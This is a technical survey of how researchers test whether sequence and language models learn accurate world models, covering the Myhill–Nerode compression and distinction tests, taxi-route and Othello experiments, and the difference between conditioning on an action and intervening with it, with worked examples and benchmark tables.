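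Some differences between states appear only in longer continuations. Suppose two boards are identical except that the first column has room for three more disks on one board and ten on the other. Any three moves that are valid on one board are valid on the other, but placing four disks in the first column is valid only on the board with room for ten. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that for any two different states of the smallest automaton that describes a world, some continuation is valid from only one of them, though it may be very long.

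Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if it predicts exactly the right set of valid next tokens after every possible sequence. But a model that does so after almost every sequence may still have missed a substantial part of the automaton.

### Compression and distinction

The Myhill–Nerode boundary between two states is the set of shortest continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second. A continuation is shortest if removing its last token would make it valid from both states. In the Connect-4 example, dropping four disks in the first column is in the boundary, but dropping those four disks and then making another move is not.

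To find the model's boundary, Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01. The model's boundary between two histories is the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after the first history but not after the second. Three scores compare this boundary with the true one.

- Compression precision uses two histories that reach the same state. There is no true boundary, so a pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 if it contains anything.
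- Distinction precision uses histories that reach different states. It is the share of the model's boundary that really is valid from the first state and invalid from the second.
- Distinction recall uses the same pairs. It is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.

If the true boundary has ten continuations and the model separates the two histories on six of them, recall is 0.6. If the model's boundary has eight continuations and six of them mark real differences, precision is 0.75.

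A tester needs to measure both compression precision and distinction recall. The uniform Connect-4 predictor accepts every continuation after every history, so its boundary is always empty. It therefore gets a perfect 1 for compression precision but 0 for distinction recall.

The boundaries are usually too large to list, so the tester samples from them. To test compression, Vafa and colleagues generate 30 complete continuations after one history and check every token in them after the other history. The test is strict because the model fails the pair if even one token falls below the threshold. With 30 tokens per continuation, the test would check 900 tokens, and a model with independent errors would fail half the pairs if only about one token in 1,300 fell below the threshold.

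### Taxi rides through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers on taxi routes written as text. Each sequence gives the origin, the destination and then the turns, such as north or south-east. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

One model was trained on the shortest path for each recorded taxi trip, another on shortest paths computed with random traffic delays added to the streets, and the third on random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn.

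| Training routes | Training sequences | Next-token test | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 31 million | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model is much better at telling states apart, but it still fails the compression test on half of the pairs of histories that reach the same state. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token after each pair, its compression score was 1.00, so all of its failures appeared in later tokens.

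The random-walk model also had the most training data. But the traffic model had about ten times as many sequences as the shortest-path model and did no better, so the variety of routes probably matters more than the amount of data.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by each model's routes. They used 6,400 generated routes and added a false street only when a route could not fit the real map. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would need flyovers. To test whether a model with a good map could produce such a map through occasional random errors, they corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

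### Detours

A planner regularly puts its model in unfamiliar situations, so Vafa and colleagues tested what happened when they replaced some of the model's turns. Each replacement was legal and left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of rides that stayed valid when the replacement was a random legal turn.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
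| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Replacing 75 per cent of turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability reduced the random-walk model's figure to 0.51. The models with better compression and distinction scores also handled detours better, though some of the difference may arise because shortest-path data contain no detours.

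The detour test is easier to run than the boundary test because it needs only a list of legal moves and a check on the final route. It is also closer to what a planner does. But it cannot show whether a ride failed because the model confused two places or because it had never learned a street.

### Othello and seating puzzles

The same pattern appeared in Othello, a board game in which different openings can lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. The two did similarly well on the next-token test. The championship model scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, while the synthetic-game model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When 10 per cent of moves were replaced with random ones, 5 per cent of the championship model's games stayed valid, compared with 97 per cent of the synthetic-game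 model's.

The championship model's low recall may also be due to its training data. Champions rarely play bad moves, so a model trained on their games may give a legal but terrible move a probability below 0.01. The test then counts the move as rejected, even if the model's internal record of the board is correct.

Vafa and colleagues tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. Each statement, such as one that puts a person in a certain seat, rules out some of the six possible arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that remain. They gave a model two different lists of statements that left the same arrangements, and after each list asked whether a further statement was possible. The table shows results for four of the eight models.

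| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but often gave inconsistent answers when they left several open. (The paper's text says that no model's compression exceeded 40 per cent, which its own figure for Qwen contradicts.)

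Ordinary mistakes could produce these scores. A pair fails if the model's two answers differ on any of five further statements. If each answer is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, the two answers agree on one statement with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all five with probability 0.82⁵, or about 0.37. A low score therefore shows that the model's answers are inconsistent, but not that it lacks a usable representation of the puzzle. All eight models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The method still works on new models because it needs only their written answers.

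### Reading the state from a model's activations

Researchers had previously looked for world models mainly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the state from weighted sums of a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In the taxi experiment, probes identified the current intersection 91, 92 and 99 per cent of the time for the three models, yet the first two had compression scores of 0.10 and 0.05. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the state, but the model may not use that information to make its predictions.

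Changing a model's activations can show whether its representation of the current state affects the moves it chooses. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, did this with the random-walk taxi model. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections, which gave a pattern they could add to the activations or remove. They then took rides that were one move from the destination and replaced the pattern for the true position with that of another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would have been correct from that other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8 per cent of cases when the edit used random intersections.

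So the model does use its record of the taxi's location, and it seems to have learned most of the streets. A probe given the model's activations and a move identified the correct next intersection for 89.2 per cent of legal moves, at intersections it had not been trained on.

Beckmann and colleagues conclude that this model represents the map accurately but sometimes tracks its position on it incorrectly. They examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test, 94 of which failed. In every pair, the activations at the end of both histories indicated the correct shared intersection, so the errors arose during the continuation. To confirm this, they kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and moved the destination farther away. Compression fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, although the activations at the end of the original routes still indicated the right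 place in 99.8 per cent of cases.

The model mostly went wrong late in a ride when the destination was still far away, which rarely happens in its training data. In those situations, the signal for the true intersection weakened, and patterns for other intersections interfered with it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with adversarial detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Many failures remained, so losing track of position may not be the only cause.

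This changes the interpretation of the 2024 result for only one of the three models, the one trained on random walks. For the models trained on the two kinds of shortest path, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the position at only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections. The new interpretation makes little difference to a planner that uses the random-walk model as it is, because an illegal move late in a rollout is equally harmful whatever caused it. But it matters for repairing the model. If the map is sound, the developer can add long rides to distant destinations to the training data, or limit how far ahead the planner looks.

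### Training for shared futures

Some researchers have changed the training objective so that models represent such histories more similarly. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to predict several future tokens. On small street networks, they compared the model's internal states for pairs of histories with the same destination and the same next position, using a similarity measure where 1 means identical in direction and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.22 with next-token training and 0.32 when the model learned to predict four tokens.

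This kind of training can also create false connections. Suppose the data contain only the routes A→C→E and B→D→E. In a minimal model of this case, training on two steps at once strengthened the connection from A to D because C and D both lead to E, even though the data contain no step from A to D. A planner could mistake such a connection for a shortcut. Zhong and colleagues added a training term that ties each predicted internal state to the one the model later reaches. This raised the similarity to 0.38, and they report fewer illegal shortcuts. However, similar internal states do not guarantee matching predictions. The same caution applies to *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), which adapts compression and distinction to internal activity by measuring how many active neurons two prompts share.

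Teoh and colleagues' method, NextLat, trains a transformer to predict its next internal state from the current one and the next token. They prove that if the model predicts both its next internal state and the next token perfectly, its internal state must be a belief state. In practice, the gain on the compression test can be small. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi models of the same size, the one trained with NextLat scored 0.556 and the one trained ordinarily scored 0.523. The difference was larger on a probe of the streets, where NextLat scored 94.8 per cent and ordinary training 81.9 per cent.

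All these tests sample their histories, so they can miss rare failures that a planner's search might find. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, search for failures directly by generating valid chess sequences designed to make a model predict an illegal next move. They tested many chess models and found such errors in all of them, though some training methods and datasets reduced the errors considerably.

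### Learning new tasks from a few examples

A planner may also need to apply what a model has learned to a new goal. If the reward depends only on the state, two histories that reach the same state should get the same predicted reward, even when the model has seen only a few examples of that reward. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, the inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when the data allow several.

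For a world with a finite number of states, the probe works like this:

1. Assign each state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained model on 100 histories with the labels of the states they reach.
3. Record the labels that it predicts for other histories.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the same pretrained model each time.
5. Measure how often two histories that reach the same state get the same predicted label, and how often histories that reach different states get different ones.

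The examples don't determine the labels of states they leave out, so no particular prediction has to be correct. The researchers look instead at the pattern over many repetitions. They rescale both measures so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 means a perfect score.

In a world where a walker moves along a line of five positions, pretraining raised a transformer's same-state score from 0.27 to only 0.48, even though the pretrained model's predicted moves were always legal. In Othello, the same-state score was 0.71 for an untrained transformer and 0.70 after pretraining, while the different-state score fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The pretrained model was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal next moves. This makes sense because next-token training rewards a model for knowing the legal moves, but a planner needs to tell such boards apart. Beckmann and colleagues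 found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where it was partly useful because confusing two intersections with the same exits does not make the next move illegal.

A model can score low on this probe and still have benefited from pretraining. On a separate task, saying which colour had more tiles on the board, the pretrained Othello transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent, although the untrained model had scored equally well on one of the probe's measures and better on the other. Vafa and colleagues find that probe scores correlate with performance on new tasks, with correlations ranging from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task and how they measure performance.

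### Orbits without Newton's law

The best-known result from the 2025 paper concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the force between a planet and its sun is

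F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

When the researchers fine-tuned the model on small tasks that depended on this state, its predictions did not follow the state closely. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), with no dependence on distance. Symbolic regression found the correct law all five times when it was given predictions from a simple method that had access to the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar examples.

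This comparison may be unfair because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so it cannot be inferred from a record of positions. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the model two labelled points from each test orbit. They trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose masses affect their paths more, and it still failed to recover the law.

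A smaller version of the test used three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the force values at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that these were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. This test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbital failure to the model's design. The original system divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so the model would learn to tolerate its own errors. What the model learned depended on how many past positions it was given.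 With two, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). With 100, the probe recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly. The model with the longer history also made better long-range predictions.

These are probe results on a simplified dataset, so they do not show how the models would generalize to new tasks. But they suggest that the right state depends on what it is used for. The ellipse is enough to predict where an undisturbed planet will be, but planning a spacecraft's engine burns requires the forces, because each burn changes the ellipse.

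### The acceptance threshold

The compression and distinction scores depend on the threshold ε. Vafa and colleagues tried several values in a separate run for the random-walk taxi model.

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They correctly conclude that the model fails at every threshold, but it scores much better at 0.0001 than at the 0.01 they used for their main results. Any fixed threshold also ignores the sizes of the differences. If a turn has probability 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another, the pair fails at the 0.01 threshold, though the difference would barely affect a planner that samples from the model. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02 passes because both are above the threshold.

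In a world with chance, the compression test can miss errors that matter. Suppose a stiff door opens on 60 per cent of attempts, but the model predicts 60 per cent after one history and 40 per cent after another that leads to the same state. The model accepts both outcomes after both histories, so it passes the test, but a planner using it would value the two histories differently. For planning, the tester should compare the probabilities themselves, or the returns that follow from them.

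### Running the test on a language world model

The taxi sequences contain only actions, so the test can ask only which actions are legal. A language world model also predicts observations, and its test should compare those. If the world is a text game that the tester can save and restart, the procedure could be:

1. Use the game to find pairs of histories that end in the same saved state, and other pairs that end in different states.
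2. Choose several sequences of further actions. For the different states, include some that have different results in the real game.
3. Run each action sequence many times in the language world model after both histories, and parse the facts from its observations.
4. Compare how often each fact appears. As a control, compare two batches of runs from the same history, which differ only by chance.
5. For the different states, check that the model's results differ where the real game's results do.

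Without a known automaton, the tester can't automatically find pairs of histories that reach the same state, but may know some changes that should not matter. For example, in a simulated terminal, creating two files in either order should leave the same files, as long as later commands don't depend on the timestamps. This test is weaker because it covers only the kinds of pairs the tester thought of.

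When part of the state is hidden, two histories can reach the same state but justify different predictions. Suppose the kitchen drawer contains the key. In one history, the player opens the drawer, sees the key and closes the drawer. In the other, the player never touches it. The game ends in the same state, but a good model's predictions about the key should be certain after the first history and uncertain after the second. A tester who paired these histories would penalize the model for using the evidence correctly. Paired histories therefore have to match in both the true state and what they reveal about it, meaning they share a belief state. In a small game, the tester can calculate the belief state by listing every starting arrangement that fits the observations. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 test does not cover worlds with hidden state, and they leave the extension beyond finite automata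 to future work.

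## Predicting the effects of chosen actions

In the kitchen game, a recorded player may go straight to the drawer because a friend revealed that the key was there. The action is then evidence about where the key is. A model trained on many such records learns that a key usually turns up after "open drawer", which is true of those players. The prediction is wrong for a planner that tries the drawer without any information about where the key is. To compare its options, a planner needs P(result | do(action)), the probability of each result if it sets the action itself. This can differ from P(result | action), the probability of the result among the cases where someone took the action.

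Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a farmer's sprinkler to explain the difference between observing an action and choosing it. The season affects both how often the sprinkler runs and how often it rains. Suppose half of all days fall in the dry season. The sprinkler runs on 90 per cent of dry-season days and 10 per cent of wet-season days, and it rains on 10 per cent of dry-season days and 60 per cent of wet-season days. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry with probability 0.9, so the chance of rain is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. But someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season by doing so, and the chance of rain is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. Choosing an action is written do(action), which deletes the term for how the action normally depends on its causes and leaves every other term unchanged.

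### The two-box case

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show what happens when a sequence predictor starts to act. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and opens a box. The expert in the paper is always right, but the argument also covers experts who make mistakes, so the expert here opens the right box 90 per cent of the time. The predictor trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

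The predictor can forecast the expert's play perfectly. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened box 1, it expects the prize with probability 0.9. Now the predictor plays by sampling a box from its own forecast, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | open box 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

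But a coin toss carries no information about the prize, so the right answer is

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = 0.5.

The predictor would have been just as confident about box 2 if it had chosen that box. It treats its own action as evidence about the world, an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. This error can change a planner's decisions. Suppose the prize is worth 1 point and asking the expert before opening a box deducts 0.2 points. The expected score is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for asking and 0.5 for guessing. The deluded model estimates 0.9 for guessing, so a planner using it would guess even if the expert's advice were perfect, since asking would then score 0.8 after the deduction.

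Looking into the box ends the delusion, but a noisy result may not. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. The two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Intervening drops P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were true.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the predictor pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If arm 3 were the best, the expert would be six times as likely to pull it than if another arm were best, and a loss would be a third as likely. A predictor that conditions on its own pull therefore raises its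 probability that arm 3 is the best from 0.20 to 0.33, despite the loss. A predictor that treats the pull as an intervention lowers that probability to 0.08.

The paper reports three runs of 20 pulls for each method. Two of the three runs with conditioning settled on a wrong arm, while all three with intervening found the best arm and pulled it in 14 of their last 15 pulls combined. These six runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to measure how often it causes trouble.

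### When observing and setting agree

The two probabilities agree if no hidden fact influences both the action and its result. If the history already shows where the prize is, the expert's choice gives no further information about its location, so conditioning on that choice doesn't distort the prediction. The same is true if the expert chooses boxes at random. For driving records, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states the condition that the logged action must carry no information about the world beyond what is in the history.

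Yu and colleagues add that the records must cover the actions in question. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) points out that when both conditions hold, an ordinary action-conditioned model can learn the right probabilities from enough logged interactions, without a special causal method.

By this standard, logs of a language agent can be safer training data than records of people. An agent such as GPT-4o chooses each action based on the text it is given. If the log contains all of that text, the action cannot reveal a key that isn't in the log. If the log omits a hint from the agent's instructions, the problem returns. Records are worse when another model has guessed the actions, for example by inferring robot commands from videos of people. Yu and colleagues warn that in that case even resetting the environment does not identify the effects of actions, because the guesses add their own errors.

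### Training on the predictor's own actions

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the predictor act during training.

1. The predictor forecasts the expert's next action, then samples its own action from the forecast. The sampled action goes into the history.
2. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, says what the right action would have been. The predictor's log loss depends on the probability it gave to that action. The expert's answer does not enter the history.
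3. The environment responds to the predictor's action, and the predictor's forecast of the response gets the usual log loss.

In the two-box game, the predictor finds the prize half the time when it makes its own choices, so the probability it assigns to finding the prize settles at 0.5. The paper proves that a flexible enough model, trained to the optimum, treats all its past actions as interventions.

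The method needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available throughout training to advise on situations the predictor has created. It also needs an environment that responds to the predictor. Recorded demonstrations provide neither. If the predictor opens box 2 where the demonstrator opened box 1, the record doesn't contain what would have followed. Collecting more records doesn't help, because another record that starts with box 2 may come from a game with the prize in a different place. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

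Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) showed in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that a predictor can correct itself without an expert by training on the results of its own actions. They used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of its code are always the same, and the last five change from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so the lock opens whenever they finish setting the last five switches. A predictor trained on their games expects its own guesses to work too. After it trained on its own games, with failures labelled as such, the divergence between the predicted and true probabilities that the lock opens fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

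The predictor's success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because better predictions do not reveal the code. A model trained only on random play opened the lock 0.05 per cent of the time, so the expert games were useful. The predictor's own games were needed mainly to correct its predictions of what its guesses would do.

### Asking for a high return

Conditioning on success produces a second form of the error. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains on the same kind of recorded runs as the Trajectory Transformer. The user enters a high return, and the model generates the actions that tended to precede it in those runs, without searching for reward.

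Suppose the earlier gamble still yields 10 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, but the safe option yields 5, and the records contain both equally often. Every run with a return of 10 came from the gamble, so a model conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles and earns 1 point on average, while the recorded behaviour averaged 3. A planner needs to know how much each action earns on average. The model instead predicts which action was taken in the lucky runs that returned 10, and conditioning on that return does not change the gamble's odds.

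In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove that a model trained on unlimited data can reliably reach a requested goal only if knowing that a run reached the goal would not change the probabilities of the environment's responses. A return of 10 fails this condition because a run earns it only when the gamble succeeds. In their own gambling task, a safe action always earns 1 point, and one of the gambles earns 1 point half the time but averages −2.5 overall. A model asked for a return of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

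Their fix, ESPER, sorts recorded runs into groups so that knowing a run's group does not help predict the environment's next response. It then replaces each run's return with the average for its group. In the 10-point example, the gambles would form one group with an average of 1 and the safe choices another with an average of 5, so asking for the highest available average gives the safe option. The table compares ESPER with return conditioning and with CQL, a standard method that estimates values. The best possible score is 1.

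| Task | Conditioned on return | CQL | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent moves | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle with random tiles | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These figures are averages over three training seeds. Paster and colleagues note that most standard tests of such methods had little or no randomness, which hid the problem. Using a different kind of network would not remove the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that much smaller models without a transformer match the Decision Transformer on most of the usual movement tasks, so the Decision Transformer's results seem to come from conditioning on the return.

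In competitive games, a high recorded return may only mean that the opponent was weak. One fix is to condition on the return against the worst-case opponent instead, but *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that the existing method for calculating this return is accurate only if the game has no chance events.

### Why imitating success often works

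Developers often train language models on the models' own successful answers, which is also a way of conditioning on success. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exactly imitating the successful runs never lowers the success rate. The gambling result is compatible with this guarantee, which covers only the chosen definition of success. If "success" means a return of 10, imitation raises the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent but lowers the average return from 3 to 1. If it means a return of at least 5, the imitator gambles only 9 per cent of the time and averages a return of 4.6. Russo warns that a threshold on returns may conflict with the true objective.

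Imitating successes may also improve results very little. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time and the other 50.5 per cent, and both appear equally often in the records. The better option accounts for 50.5 per cent of the successes, so imitating them achieves only 1 per cent of the improvement that would come from always choosing it.

A model that conditions on success can misjudge an action even when luck isn't the cause, because the people in its data followed that action with bad ones. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses three cards, each a diamond or a heart. A player who starts with a diamond always wins if the next two cards are also diamonds, and otherwise loses. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next. If the recorded players chose at random, only a quarter of those who started with a diamond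 won. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then choose two more diamonds and win every time.

Training the model on its own wins corrects this, because it then learns from a player who follows a diamond with two more. The odds of starting with a diamond double with each round, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this retraining converges on the best policy when the reward is a single win or loss at the end and the original policy gives every action some chance.

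### The branch test

A held-out test on recorded actions can't detect whether a predictor treats chosen actions as if they were observed ones, because a predictor with this error is still accurate when the expert chose the actions. To detect the error, the tester has to set actions in the real environment.

1. Choose a history and save the environment's state.
2. Choose several actions, including the one the recorded policy would probably take, plausible alternatives and some that are rare in the records.
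3. Restore the state, execute one action and continue for a fixed number of steps with a fixed policy. Repeat this many times for each action.
4. Do the same in the model, starting from the same history.
5. For each action, compare the predicted and real averages of an outcome such as success. For each pair of actions, compare the predicted and real differences.
6. As a control for chance, run two batches with the same action.

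Differences between branches matter most for choosing an action, but they can hide an error that all the branches share. In the two-box game, the deluded model predicts a 0.9 probability of finding the prize in either box, when the real probability is 0.5 for both. The predicted and real differences between the boxes are both zero, so the model passes a test that compares only differences. Adding a third branch, in which the player takes a certain 0.7 points instead, exposes the error, because the model predicts that opening a box is 0.2 points better when it is really 0.2 points worse. The set of branches should therefore include an action whose result does not depend on the suspected hidden fact.

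Besides rare actions, *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes testing kinds of intervention that were absent from training. It forecasts that large general-purpose predictors will handle familiar substitutions well but degrade sharply on new objects and delayed effects. This forecast still has to be tested.

Branch tests measure the effects of interventions. A counterfactual question in the technical sense also depends on what actually happened. An example is whether another action would have worked on the same occasion that this attempt failed. *CG-World* (2026), a protocol for recording branches in simulated worlds, classifies a branch as strictly counterfactual only if it also preserves the chance events of the original run. *WhatIf* (2026) points out that two models can predict the same effect for every intervention but different outcomes on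 individual occasions. For instance, two doors that each open half the time may open on the same occasions or on opposite ones. This difference does not matter to a planner that must pick one door to get the best average result.

### Actions in text as evidence about the writer

Like replay, the branch test suits language models that simulate a terminal, a set of software tools or a text game, but most other text comes from no environment that a tester can reset. Such text also has far more hidden causes than a game does, because people write about actions they took for their own reasons. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes prompting as conditioning on a certain text existing in the world. A prompt that reports an action therefore also suggests what kind of person wrote it and in what situation.

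Suppose a language model has learned about computer repairs from an online forum. Half the faults are simple and half are serious. Restarting fixes 60 per cent of simple faults and 10 per cent of serious ones, and reinstalling the software fixes 80 and 30 per cent respectively. People usually reinstall only after easier steps have failed, so 90 per cent of the posts about reinstalling concern serious faults, while 90 per cent of the posts about restarting concern simple ones.

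| Action | Success in the forum posts | Success when someone sets the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart | 55% | 35% |
| Reinstall | 35% | 55% |

A planner that relies on the forum's success rates restarts the computer, although reinstalling works better for both kinds of fault. A more accurate model of the forum would lead to the same mistake. If the prompt includes the fault's severity, the problem disappears, because the choice of repair then gives no further information about severity.

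A tester who can reset the environment can check whether a model treats a command as evidence about the computer's state. The tester writes two prompts with the same command, one attributing it to an experienced engineer and the other to a script that picked it at random. The computer responds to the command the same way in both cases, so the real results from the same saved state should match. If the model predicts more success for the engineer's command, it is using the choice of command as evidence about the state. That may be reasonable when a real engineer knew something about the computer, but it is wrong when the planner chose the command itself.

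*Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) describes a way to sample interventions from a language model. The user supplies a diagram of which variables cause which, and the model generates each variable from a prompt that contains only its causes. In the computer example, the model would generate the fault first and then the result of a repair set by the user, so the repair could not influence the fault. The accuracy of the samples is limited by the accuracy of the diagram and the language model's knowledge of each step.

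A language model's own output can mislead it in the same way. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. People who named a paper's author in the training text usually knew who the author was, so the model treats the name as evidence and continues as if Maxwell wrote the paper. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a chat model should learn to treat its own words and the user's as different kinds of evidence, even when the words are identical.

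*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a related effect. The experimenters interrupted a model's written reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence asserting that the action it currently favoured was correct. The average probability of that action rose from 0.757 to 0.989, although the sentence contained no new observation. This shows how strongly a model can react to an unsupported statement in its own reasoning, but it isn't a direct test of self-delusion, because the experimenters wrote the sentence and it made an explicit claim.

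### Measured effects in a strategy game

Yu and colleagues found few tests of interventions in the literature on world models for physical tasks. For language models, the most extensive recent measurement is *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, expand and fight. At saved points in the game, the researchers made one of 11 kinds of edit, such as adding money to a treasury or changing a civilization's attitudes, and let the game continue. They also ran an unedited control and a placebo edit that should make little or no difference.

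Eleven language models read reports of the game and forecast quantities such as population and military strength, with and without the edit. The main score for the size of an effect is

capture = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − real effect|) / (sum of |real effect|).

Capture is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a forecast of no effect. If an edit adds 10 units and the model predicts 25, capture is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5, so a forecast can have the right direction and still score worse than predicting no change. Chance events in the game limit achievable capture to about 0.39.

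The direction score is 0 at the chance baseline and at most 0.92. Specificity is 1 minus the ratio of the average predicted effect of placebo edits to that of real edits, so it is 0 for a model that predicts the same average effect for both. The ordinary forecasting score is 0 for a forecast that extends the current trend. The table shows five of the eleven models and an expert system that combines GPT-5.6 Sol with tools, a manual of the game's rules, and patterns from other games.

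| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effect | Capture | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.21 | 0.30 | −0.61 | 0.19 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.08 | −0.16 | −0.63 | −0.33 |
| Expert system | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.86 |

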